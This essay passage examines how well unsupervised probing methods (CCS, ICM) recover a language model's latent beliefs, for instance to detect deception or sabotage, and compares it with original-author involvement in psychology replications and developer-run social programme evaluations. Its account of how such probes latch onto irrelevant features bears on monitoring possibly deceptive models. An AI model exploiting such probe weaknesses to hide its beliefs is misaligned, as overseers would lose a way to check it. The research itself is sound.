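CCS was four points better than the adjusted answers and closed about a quarter of the gap between them and a probe trained with labels. The third method, a standard technique called principal component analysis (PCA), does not use the rule that the probabilities should add up to one, yet it did almost as well as CCS. The original paper therefore already contained a hint that most of CCS's performance did not come from the formula.

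In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 80 per cent. The gap suggests that the model encoded correct answers that it did not output, but the researchers acknowledged in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may only have been a reaction to an unusual prompt. They also said they had not tested CCS on models that were actively lying.

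### What Burns said it was for

That month Collin Burns, one of the paper's two lead authors, explained on an alignment forum how CCS might fit into a larger plan. He imagined a future model that learns to predict text and comes to know much more than people do. Its answers might still be predictions of what a person would write, so he wanted to read its beliefs from its internal activations.

Burns listed several things the paper had not shown, including that future models would represent truth in a simple way on questions people can't answer, and that CCS could separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He expected a future model to represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as its own belief and a typical person's belief. Researchers could extend CCS to list them all, then use further tests to pick the right one. He guessed that this would take one to three bits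 of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

He also suggested such a test. On a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50 per cent, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 100.

Christiano's remarks about Ought's experiments and longer debates also came before the results, but they were much less detailed. Readers could compare Burns's post with later tests and see whether he was changing his proposal to escape them. He left himself some leeway in the discussion of the post, where he was 75 to 80 per cent confident that future models would represent truth in the way he needed, but based most of that confidence on researchers being able to modify a model easily if it did not.

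### Twenty probes or one feature

Fabien Roger re-examined the method in March 2023 (*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*). The released code had major bugs, and he thanked Burns and Haotian Ye, the other lead author, for answering many questions. Outsiders needed some help even though the method fits in one line, but little of that help can have been tacit knowledge.

Some of his results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the questions together did about as well as separate probes for each set, so CCS was finding something that the sets had in common. But untrained probes with random settings averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy sets, partly because researchers could reverse a probe's answers if it was usually wrong. Comparing CCS with a coin toss therefore made it look better than it was. On questions it hadn't trained on, its loss was sometimes above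 0.20, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4.

Roger also trained a series of 20 probes, each restricted to a direction in the activations at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their accuracy fell only slightly along the series. He concluded that there were many truth-like features, and that choosing among the probes and their combinations would take at least 20 bits of information. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million candidates, far more than Burns had expected.

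One of the originators replied in the comments, agreed with most of the analysis and accepted a correction to a misleading figure. They disputed the conclusion about many features, because 20 probes can point in different directions and still give the same answers. Suppose a model stores 20 numbers for each text, all +1 if the text is true and all −1 if it is false. Each number would make a perfect probe, but all 20 represent the same feature.

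This objection is fair, and other people can check it by comparing the probes' answers question by question. Roger's figures already support it to some extent. For one model, the first probe was 92 per cent accurate and the second 91 per cent, so they must have agreed on at least 83 per cent of the questions. But any two accurate probes have to agree on questions whose answers people know. They could still disagree on the harder questions that Burns's plan is about, and these data would not show it.

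### Banana and shed

Rohin Shah, who had defended factored cognition against Wentworth, was part of a Google DeepMind team that hoped to use CCS to detect deception. The team spent a long time trying to make the method work before publishing *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023).

The paper's first theorem is short enough to check by hand. Take any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If it does, let the probe give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, and if it doesn't, the reverse. In both cases the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is

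[1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, or [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0.

This is a perfect score, better than the sensible probe's 0.05 above, although this probe only counts letters. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, covers probes that aren't completely certain. For any such probe and any property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers follow that property.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that this proves only that such probes exist mathematically. A probe as simple as the one in CCS may be unable to express them, and training may never find them, so the researchers ran experiments to see what training does find.

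In one experiment, researchers gave the model film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS usually identified a review's sentiment without these words, but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when they were added. The researchers had trained 50 probes from different random starting points, and many of these classified the prompts perfectly by their last word.

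One reader found this puzzling, since both texts in a pair end with the same word and a probe that detected that word would give both the same probability. The theorem suggests that a probe can instead respond to the combination, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations. The loss is then close to zero, and the probe's answer depends only on the added word. In the discussion, one of the outside testers said the model did seem to represent such combinations, but that the team had left the supporting evidence out of the paper, so readers could not fully check the claim.

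Other experiments used more natural distractions. In one, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. The prompt did not state her answer to the final question, yet almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer she would have given.

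These results don't show that the probes had found Alice's beliefs inside the model. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that a probe could do equally well in the first Alice experiment by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one in her stated opinion. When they tried to find the mistaken beliefs of people with particular political views, the probes they got were inconsistent and inaccurate.

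Other critics had reached similar conclusions. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that it finds truth. Scott Emmons had noticed in the original results that PCA was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. The DeepMind team found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy would explain.

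### Were the outside tests fair?

The originators of CCS had argued that few features besides truth would fit its formula. The "Banana" experiment is a fair counterexample to that argument, because a single irrelevant word fit the formula and the probe detected it instead of truth. A defender of CCS could object that nobody adds "Banana" to real questions, but the experiment wasn't meant to estimate how often CCS fails in ordinary use.

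The DeepMind team also got accurate probes with ordinary prompts, as in the original paper, which rules out a faulty implementation of CCS as the explanation. The team used one wording per set of questions where Burns and colleagues had used several, but it checked this change and found that extra wordings did not systematically help. In a less artificial experiment, the researchers asked the model to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS was more accurate when the prompt began with instructions to take questions literally, although such instructions don't change which answers are true.

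Burns commented on drafts of the paper but does not appear to have published a reply. The team reported one important disagreement with the originators. It thought they had given no evidence that a model's own knowledge was among the features CCS had found.

### The method and the larger plan

The originators' written claims make it possible to judge the criticism without a ruling from Burns.

| Claim from December 2022 | What the outside tests found | How it stands |
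|---|---|---|
| Few features besides truth fit the formula | Any yes–no property can fit it, and training sometimes finds an irrelevant one | Refuted as a reason to trust CCS |
| CCS can't yet separate a model's belief from human opinion | Probes followed Alice's opinion | Supported |
| Models will represent only a few truth-like features | Twenty accurate probes, possibly of one feature | Open |
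| Further tests can pick out the model's own belief | Not tested | Open |

Burns said a year before the Alice experiments that CCS was never supposed to separate one person's belief from another's, so the experiments mainly count against people who had expected more of CCS than he did. If he had said this only afterwards, readers might have suspected an excuse.

His post is less helpful about the third claim because it leaves "truth-like" vague. Burns suggested searching for every feature that satisfies logical consistency. If a feature only has to satisfy the rule that probabilities add up to one, then a feature for "Banana" is truth-like too, and the list could be very long. Even 20 questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of yes and no, and by the theorem, each has a probe with a perfect score. The simple probes in CCS may not be able to express them all, but the formula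 itself doesn't limit the list.

Burns could reply that he had planned to add more rules. For example, "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" should be true only if both halves are. A probe that counts letters would often break this rule. But Farquhar and colleagues argued that a model's representation of somebody else's beliefs could satisfy it, along with most other rules of logic. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Burns thought it would rarely be useful for a model to compute whether Bill Gates in particular would believe something unless the prompt called for it. The two sides disagreed about how many of these representations a model actively uses, and neither had measured it.

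The DeepMind team distinguished the method from the plan. In a post about the paper, it put the chance that CCS would be directly useful for alignment below 5 per cent, but gave the wider family of unsupervised consistency-based methods about 30 per cent. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. Outsiders could show that the formula doesn't single out truth because Burns had stated it precisely. He had also described the plan clearly enough for them to see what he hadn't promised, but he had not said what would make him give it up.

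### Successors

Researchers still use CCS and try to improve it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks the method, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends it while interpreting the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The outside tests give good reason to doubt that interpretation, but they don't refute the weaker claim that probes can recover information related to truth without labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the original work as evidence for this weaker claim, and the accuracy figures support it when no stronger feature interferes.

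Both Burns and his critics wanted better ways to test such methods. Researchers deliberately trained knowledge into models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) so that they could compare what a model had learned with its output. Simple probes recovered answers that did not appear in the models' outputs.

Burns and Roger later worked together on a successor to CCS, called internal coherence maximization, or ICM (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). ICM searches for a set of labels, y, for a collection of examples, x, that makes the following score as high as possible:

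U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part penalises labels that can't all be right, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled correct. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, ICM did as well as training on correct labels. It also predicted the sex of a blog's author with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for people. Wen and colleagues thought the first results were too good to be true, so they removed the labels from their data files and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code.

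ICM's success doesn't vindicate CCS, because ICM departs from what Burns had proposed. In 2022 he avoided using a model's outputs because they mostly predict what people would say, whereas ICM relies on the model's own predictions of the labels. Wen and colleagues also designed a task to show where ICM fails. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. ICM did no better than guessing, since it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. This limitation is close to the DeepMind team's criticism of CCS, and this time Burns was a co-author of the paper that reported it.

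Roger also helped with a March 2026 stress test that addresses the complaint about artificial distractions. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried CCS and other methods on real political statements and online comments. The prompts clearly stated what to judge, but most methods followed whichever feature was most prominent. For the political statements, this was the side a statement favoured rather than whether it was true. Performance also often fell when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if developers were looking for rare acts of sabotage. Combining several probes or adding some easy labelled examples sometimes helped, but no method did well reliably.

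A supporter of ICM could object that Canavan and colleagues did not test it. They used a method that needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. When they mixed political questions with mathematics, this method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Roger had worked on both projects and might have a good idea whether ICM would do the same, but a sceptic doesn't have to rely on his judgement. Canavan and colleagues released their code and encouraged others to use their datasets, so anyone can run ICM on the same questions.

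## Psychology: original authors and the replication of their findings

No one in the disputes over alignment proposals ran the same test twice, once with the originator's advice and once without it. Psychologists have done this with published findings in their own field. They did so because many of these findings did not replicate, meaning other researchers repeated the experiment and did not get the same result. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to repeat published studies, reported replicating only 36 of 97 findings. Original authors often replied that the replicators had done the experiment badly.

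### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought replicators had too much freedom to call their work a faithful copy of someone else's. In 2014 he proposed four rules in *A New Etiquette for Replication*.

1. Before collecting data, the replicator sends the original author a detailed plan, including computer programs and, where relevant, a video.
2. The author has a limited time, perhaps a month, to suggest changes.
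3. The replicator may reject a suggestion but must explain why in detail.
4. The whole correspondence goes on record, and reviewers use it to judge how reasonable each side was.

Kahneman's scientific reason was that published methods leave things out, much as Collins found among the laser builders. Psychologists usually paraphrase the instructions they gave participants, although the exact wording and even the font can affect behaviour. He expected original authors to be better than replicators at noticing when a small change might matter. He was also concerned about fairness. People tend to believe the more recent result, so even a rumour of a failed replication damages the original author's reputation, and few people suspect that the replication was at fault.

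He did not fully trust original authors either, and expected many to be tempted to sabotage a replication. His rules therefore let them advise and object, but gave them no final say. Their objections would be recorded before anyone had seen the data, and reviewers would decide how much weight to give those objections.

The blog post *Psychology's real replication problem* (2014) called a duty to consult original authors "nonsense". The blogger agreed that talking to them can be productive, but argued that anyone may test a published claim without permission, and that psychologists should write better methods sections if the current ones omit details they know to be important. A commenter, whom the blogger evidently took to be Kahneman, asked whether people would be equally upset by publishing a false finding of their own and by publishing a failed replication that wrongly cast doubt on a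 colleague's study. The blogger answered that larger samples and repeated replications, unlike etiquette, reduce both kinds of error.

Another commenter had translated the memoir of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who committed fraud. As a student, Stapel used to ask other researchers for their materials, which often came with handwritten warnings. According to these notes, one experiment worked only on paper, not on a computer, and another needed a break of exactly three minutes. Stapel is not a reliable witness, but the translator saw no reason for him to invent this. A replicator without such a note might fail through no fault of their own. But the notes also suggest that the senders didn't know why their experiments worked, and perhaps had kept only the versions that happened to succeed.

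Gelman (2014), a statistician, thought collaboration with original authors was fine but said nobody should require or even expect it. Mitchell (2014) doubted that failed replications deserved much weight. He cited an effect that one team had found and another, following the same method, had not, and concluded that some replicators can't produce even an effect known to be reliable. This argument is circular in the same way as the dispute over Weber's detectors, because whether the effect is real is usually the question at issue.

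Original authors also have a reason not to help. One of them explained on the University of Cambridge website that if an author advises the replicators and the study then fails, people will treat the failure as even stronger evidence against the original work, because the author approved the method. If the author refuses, the refusal may become public. Advice given beforehand is still useful to everyone else, since it makes the result harder to dismiss later.

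### Objections to the first Many Labs project

Kahneman's proposal appeared alongside several commentaries on the first Many Labs project, in which teams repeated 13 findings with 36 groups of participants and confirmed 10. Some of the original authors had raised objections that could be checked against the data.

In the 1980s, Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack found that people report watching more television when the answer options run to higher numbers. They designed their two scales around German viewing habits of about two hours a day. In May 2013 they advised the replicators to design new scales, because Americans now watched more than five hours a day and both old scales would look low to them. The replicators kept the old scales and found a difference of 0.51 standard deviations between people given the two scales, close to the original 0.50. The difference varied no more across samples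 than chance would explain. The replicators pointed out that most of their participants were students, who watch much less television than the average American. Schwarz and Strack's concern was reasonable and they raised it in good time, but the old scales still worked.

Ferguson, Carter and Hassin had reported that seeing an American flag makes Americans more favourable to Republican positions. The finding did not replicate, and they accepted this. They had helped to make the replication's materials nearly identical to their own. Afterwards they suggested that the flag's associations had changed since 2009, and that other tasks in the session had already reminded participants of the United States. To test the second suggestion, the replicators analysed only the 421 people who had seen the flag task first, and again found no effect. Ferguson and her colleagues also noticed a mistake in how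 the replicators had set up a statistical model. The replicators thanked them and corrected it, but the corrected model did not support the original authors' predictions either.

Originators can also complain that a test was too easy. In one experiment that did replicate, people thought that a man who rolled three sixes must have been throwing dice for longer than a man who rolled two sixes and a three. The effect appeared in 30 of 36 attempts. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, pointed out that all 36 used the same story about dice. They had more confidence in their own earlier study, which ran in a single laboratory but used 16 different situations.

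### Ten experiments, each run two ways

These cases are too few and too varied to show how often an ignored warning explains a failure. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this systematically. Teams in the Reproducibility Project had asked the original authors to comment on the replication plans, and in 11 cases the authors had raised concerns that the final design did not address. Only one of the 11 replications succeeded. In 2016 critics of the project cited the unresolved concerns as a likely explanation for the failures.

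Ebersole and colleagues found enough laboratories to repeat 10 of the 11 studies. They revised each plan to meet the original author's concerns and submitted it to a journal for peer review before collecting any data. The original authors could act as reviewers, and if they were unavailable or unwilling, the editor asked other experts. The teams made every change that the reviewers considered important and that resources allowed. They then ran the old and revised versions of each plan, with a total of 13,955 participants at 59 sites.

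Some of the changes were very specific. In one study, young children saw frogs instead of caterpillars as the comparison pictures, and the screen was larger. In another, students at elite universities replaced online workers, who might have been distracted or cared less about the scenarios. In a third, participants first watched a video about affirmative action, in case they were unfamiliar with the subject.

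The researchers measured the effects as correlations, r, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum.

| | Median effect (r) | Median number of participants | Significant, in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | .37 | 76 | 10 of 10 |
| First replications | .11 | 85.5 | 1 of 10 |
| Old plan, run again | .04 | 562.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Revised plan | .05 | 629.5 | 2 of 10 |

If the original results had been accurate, about nine of the ten revised studies should have produced a significant effect. The revisions were supposed to explain the average gap of .27 between these ten original studies and their first replications, but they increased the average effect by only .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the data, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78 per cent smaller than those first published.

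An objection made in advance therefore doesn't show that the fault it identifies caused the failure. Nobody had invented these objections to explain away a result, and many of the faults may have been real. But an effect can be tiny or absent even when the experiment testing for it is poorly designed.

One revision may have helped. The original study examined how people react to being the victim or perpetrator of a wrong. In the old plan, participants read about an employee who had taken two weeks off for a honeymoon. In the revised plan, they read about an unemployed student whose roommate had found someone else to share the rent, which the researchers expected to seem more familiar. The effect rose from .02 to .09, a statistically significant difference (p = .012). But with ten such comparisons, the chance of getting at least one result that extreme by luck is about 11 per cent, and the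 revised effect was still smaller than the original effect of .27. In another study, the effect rose from .06 to .23 when the researchers excluded people who had taken psychology or economics courses and kept the participants apart. But only 119 people took part in that revised version, too few to be confident that it had worked better.

Ebersole and colleagues also let 31 researchers bet on the results. The bettors expected about three studies in ten to succeed under either plan, so they did not think the revisions would make much difference. They were right about that, but they were poor at predicting which studies would succeed.

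Few of these ten effects seem to be large and real, so the experiment cannot show how much an original author's advice helps with effects that are. Advice may be essential when the original works, as the lasers did, and almost useless when the original result was mostly luck. A group testing an alignment proposal usually doesn't know in advance which case applies.

### Terror management, with and without advice

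An earlier project, Many Labs 4, tried to measure the value of original authors' involvement more directly. It used a well-known 1994 experiment on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing that they will die by clinging to the values of their culture. Americans who had thought about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group who had imagined watching television. Psychologists call this the mortality salience effect.

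Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, three of the project's researchers, say they wanted a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on practical know-how. They recruited 21 American laboratories and randomly assigned about half to design their own replication from the published article, without asking experts for help. The other laboratories followed a common plan that included advice and informal tips from several of the original authors. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the two groups would have been good evidence of the advice's value.

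Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues called this "the worst possible outcome", because without an effect they could not measure how much advice improves a replication. Their 2019 preprint, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues), called the results "non-diagnostic" on this question. The results still counted against the original finding, which the researchers thought was either false or dependent on conditions that nobody yet understood or that no longer existed.

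One original author had said that they would not run the study at that time. The laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after the election of Donald Trump, when Americans' feelings about their country may have been unusual. The researchers took steps to address the concern, but said that the original authors' advice was not an endorsement. This objection is harder to test than the one about frogs and caterpillars, because nobody can rerun the experiment with the same people in a quieter year. Others can still look for the effect at another time, and Klein and colleagues called for a new study with predictions and analyses fixed in advance.

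### The dispute over exclusions

The preprint covered all 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants. In 2020 Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski objected that its authors had not followed their own preregistered plan. The critics said the plan required at least 40 people in each experimental condition, or 80 per laboratory. When they left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction. Pyszczynski was a founder of terror management theory and an author of the 1994 study, so he had a great deal at stake.

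The final version, *Many Labs 4*, came out in 2022 with 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues report in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* that, for this version, the project's researchers left out all the data that some of the laboratories working without advice had collected before the preregistration date, 15 February 2017. This removed 566 people. They also dropped laboratories with 60 or fewer participants, which removed about another 115. The combined effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

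Hoogeveen and colleagues analysed the data under both sides' rules and under their own. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 to 1 against the effect means the data were five times as likely under no effect as under a positive effect of the same size everywhere.

| Whose rules, and which participants | Participants | Estimated effect | Bayes factor |
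|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues: everyone | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 to 1 against |
| Chatard and colleagues: everyone | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 against |
| Chatard and colleagues: white and US-born | 378 | 0.14 | 1.1 to 1 in favour |
| Chatard and colleagues: also strongly American in identity | 225 | 0.18 | 1.3 to 1 in favour |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues: everyone | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 to 1 against |

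The narrower groups reflect the original authors' view that the effect may appear only in people who identify strongly with American culture. The critics' main analyses also kept only the laboratories that had received advice, which left seven. Under the critics' rules, someone who began at even odds would end up between 32 and 56 per cent confident that the effect existed, compared with 9 per cent if almost all the data were used.

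Pyszczynski and his colleagues therefore had a legitimate complaint about procedure. The preprint had included laboratories of every size, and the final paper excluded the smallest, though it set the cutoff lower than the critics wanted. Hoogeveen and colleagues thought the plan could be read in more than one way. But the critics were wrong to treat their analysis as support for the theory, because it discarded up to nine-tenths of the participants and left too few to settle the question either way.

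Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried all 45 distinct combinations of the exclusion rules. Only two favoured the effect, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. An earlier version, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), ended its abstract by claiming that such small effects make the whole field of mortality salience studies uninformative. The later abstract claims only that most of the analyses count against the effect. Because the data were public, anyone could apply Pyszczynski's rule without having to decide whether he was too biased to be worth hearing.

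### Original authors who committed themselves

Lakens (2022), a psychologist, considers failed replications with original authors on the team to be the strongest evidence that psychology has a replication problem. Original authors who have designed what they regard as the best possible test can't easily blame a failure to replicate on one of the auxiliary assumptions that Duhem described. Lakens says that original authors in such studies sign off on the final design. That goes too far for Many Labs 4, one of his examples, because its researchers warned that the original authors had not endorsed it.

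A better example is a 2021 replication that tested the claim that people respond faster when their hand movement matches the direction of an action in a sentence, known as the action-sentence compatibility effect. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak, who reported the effect in 2002, took part in the replication, as did Lakens. Before collecting data, the team agreed that a difference of less than 50 milliseconds would be negligible and inconsistent with the theory. The original experiments had used between 44 and 72 people each, while the new one had 903 native English speakers and 375 other participants. The typical differences were close to zero, well within the range the team had agreed to treat as negligible.

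Glenberg and Kaschak had in effect judged the fairness of the test before they knew which judgment would save their finding. Christiano similarly accepted short stories as a fair subject for debate, but never said how long the debates should be or how accurate the judges should be. The number of milliseconds is the important difference, because without it the two psychologists could have called a very small effect encouraging.

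### A reminder of death that did work

Replications that involve the original authors don't always fail. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated an experiment that David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes had published in 2012. Trafimow and Hughes reviewed the plan, and the replicators made every change they recommended. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries took part, with 3,447 participants after exclusions, according to the abstract.

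Participants wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word puzzle, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the puzzle, they filled in missing letters, so that "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death led people to produce slightly more words related to death, especially when they went straight to the puzzle. In the analysis closest to the original, people who had written about death and gone straight to the puzzle produced 0.08 more such words than everyone else, compared with 0.36 in 2012.

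The result gives terror management theory only limited support. It shows that researchers can make people think about death, which the theory requires, but not that these thoughts strengthen people's attachment to their culture, which Many Labs 4 had tested. It also contradicts the theory's founders, who held that people at first suppress thoughts of death, so the effects appear after a delay. Trafimow and Hughes had reported the opposite, and this result matches theirs. Since every laboratory used the plan they had reviewed, the successful replication can't show that their advice was necessary.

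Some social psychologists defend older findings by arguing that projects with many laboratories are often poor tests, because participants pay little attention to a brief task that means nothing to them. This worry is reasonable, since Rife and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their 4,641 participants for reasons such as leaving questions blank, ignoring the instructions or finishing in under five minutes. But inattention is a weaker explanation for what Many Labs 5 found, because replacing online participants with students hardly changed the results of two of its studies, one of which was explicitly moved to the laboratory.

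Researchers can also check whether a reminder of death has worked by counting the death-related words people form in a word puzzle, much as Ruth's critics could check their set-up with planted errors. On the more common version of the puzzle, the reminder added an average of 0.17 words out of a possible six. Rife and colleagues suggest that this may be too little to change anyone's attitudes, which would explain why Many Labs 4 failed even if the theory is true. Supporters who accept this explanation also have to explain how similar reminders produced the large effects in the published studies.

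## Social programmes: developers who evaluate their own work

In the psychology replications, original authors mostly gave advice while other people ran the experiments. Developers of social programmes often design a scheme to prevent crime or teach reading, help to deliver it, and then measure whether it worked. Independent researchers have tested many similar schemes, and sometimes the same ones. When criminologists and education researchers compare the results, they usually find that developers report larger effects than independent researchers do.

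In 2005 the criminologists Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan reviewed 50 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). Twelve had checked whether effects depended on the evaluator's influence over the treatment, and in 11 of those, more influence went with larger effects. If influence made no difference, at least 11 of the 12 would point that way only about 0.3 per cent of the time, though this assumes the meta-analyses were independent, and some may have pooled the same trials. Petrosino and Soydan then pooled 300 randomised trials of crime-reduction programmes aimed at individuals, and found that highly influential evaluators reported substantially larger effects. In his 2009 paper *In Support of Disciplined Passion*, David Olds, who developed a programme of home visits by nurses, summarised the contrast more starkly, writing that the developers' trials showed large effects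 on reoffending and the independent ones showed none.

### The high fidelity view and the cynical view

Petrosino and Soydan discussed two explanations for why developers get better results when they evaluate their own programmes. On the high fidelity view, developers deliver the programme as it was designed. On the cynical view, their conflict of interest inflates the results. In 2009 Manuel Eisner, a criminologist at Cambridge, asked whether researchers could reject the cynical view, and described four prevention programmes that had done well in their developers' studies but not in independent trials.

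Despite its name, the cynical view doesn't require dishonesty. Eisner later gave a seminar at the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, partly on how results can be biased without anyone deliberately manipulating the data. For example, a developer might leave pupils who missed most of the lessons out of the analysis, on the plausible grounds that they never really received the programme. If those pupils were also the weakest readers, and the comparison group still includes pupils like them, the programme will look better than it is.

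The two views make different predictions, which researchers could test in several ways.

| What researchers could do | High fidelity view | Cynical view |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers deliver the programme while outsiders measure the results | Effects stay large | Effects shrink |
| Let outsiders deliver it and record how well they do so | Effects grow as delivery improves | A gap remains even when delivery is good |
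| Replace the developer's own test with a standard one | The gap remains | The gap narrows |
| Publish every trial, including failures | The gap remains | The gap narrows |

Both views could be partly right. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang, replying to Eisner, also suggested that developers may choose to work where they can already tell that the staff are competent. Their programmes would then do better even if the developers contributed nothing to delivery and analysed the results impartially.

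### What happens when delivery improves

Few evaluators collect the evidence needed to decide between these views. According to Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, only a small share of published criminal justice evaluations cover even the basics of how faithfully staff delivered a programme. Two of Eisner's four examples do include such evidence, but they support opposite views.

Reconnecting Youth brought together young people at high risk of using drugs. Its developers reported benefits, but independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm was greater where staff followed the programme more closely. If the high fidelity view were right about this programme, following it more closely should have reduced the harm. Olds points out that the developers' study was seriously flawed because they had not assigned people at random, and refusal to take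 part was far more common among those offered the programme than in the comparison group.

Project ALERT, a school programme against substance abuse, fits the high fidelity view better. In the developers' trials, teachers delivered it and fewer children started using cigarettes or marijuana. In the independent trial, adults and teenagers hired from outside the schools delivered it, and it had no overall effect. The independent evaluators later found that groups led by more conscientious, sociable and confident adults did benefit. They had no obvious reason to favour someone else's programme, but they reported this benefit after finding no overall effect, and a leader's personality is not the same as fidelity.

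Olds cites a review of more than 500 studies which concluded that well-implemented programmes have effects two to three times as large as poorly implemented ones. Differences in delivery could therefore, in principle, explain the whole gap between developers' results and those of independent evaluators, but only if nearly all the developers' trials were well run and nearly all the independent ones badly run. The review's comparison also has the weakness that Sherman and Strang identified, which is that places that can deliver a programme well may get better results for other reasons.

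### How much fidelity would have to explain

Mental health services and prisons use standard assessment tools to judge how likely someone is to be violent. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected tests of nine common tools on 104 samples, totalling 30,165 people. Designers of the tool being tested had helped to write up the results for 12 of those samples.

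The researchers measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that someone who went on to offend had received a moderate or high risk rating, divided by the same odds for someone who did not offend. A tool that predicts no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' samples and 3.08 in the independent ones.

Suppose that all the designers' studies used the tools properly, that the two sets of studies were otherwise alike, and that fidelity accounts for a share s of the gap. Because odds ratios multiply, the true ratio for a properly used tool is

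D = 3.08 × (6.22 ÷ 3.08)ˢ.

The last column of the table shows what this would mean if assessors also gave half of the non-offenders a moderate or high rating.

| Share of the gap due to fidelity | Odds ratio when used properly | Offenders rated moderate or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 75% |
| A quarter | 3.67 | 79% |
| Half | 4.38 | 81% |
| Three-quarters | 5.22 | 84% |
| All | 6.22 | 86% |

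The designers' figure is right only if fidelity explains the entire gap, which would require a lot of misuse. If half of the independent studies had used the tools properly and achieved 6.22, the other half would have to average about 1.5 for the overall figure to be 3.08. If more than about 62 per cent had used them properly, the rest would have to average below 1, meaning the tools were worse than useless in those studies. Even if there was that much misuse, 3.08 would be the better guide for a hospital whose staff will use the tool as most people do.

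The independent results varied much more than chance would explain, while the designers' results did not. This would be expected if some outsiders had misused the tools, but the independent studies also covered a wider range of tools. About a third of their samples involved two tools that no designer's study had covered, one of which was made to measure personality, not to predict violence.

Singh and colleagues checked whether better practice in the designers' studies explained the gap, but neither the assessors' training nor the agreement between them accounted for it. This is only weak evidence against the high fidelity view, because researchers had reported training for just 37 samples and checked agreement in 56. Singh and colleagues said they lacked the details to examine fidelity properly.

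The gap is also less certain than it looks from the two headline figures. When the researchers counted people at moderate risk as low risk instead of high, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders. After they controlled for the participants' age and ethnicity and the type of offence, the estimated gap was slightly larger but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The designers also studied a larger share of the tools that leave the final rating to a clinician, and those tools tended to be more accurate. The designers' ratio was 1.7 times the independent one among those tools and 2.1 times among tools that calculate a score, but neither difference was statistically significant.

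Earlier reviewers had disagreed about whether the tools did better in their designers' studies than in independent ones. In 2008, Blair and colleagues found that three of the tools did, with average correlations of 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in the independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of those three, then added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy in both groups. A student whose supervisors had designed other tools also found no difference. These reviewers may have been right, and including unpublished work was a sensible improvement. But neither review formally tested the difference, and in both cases people with a stake in the tools helped decide whether such a stake matters.

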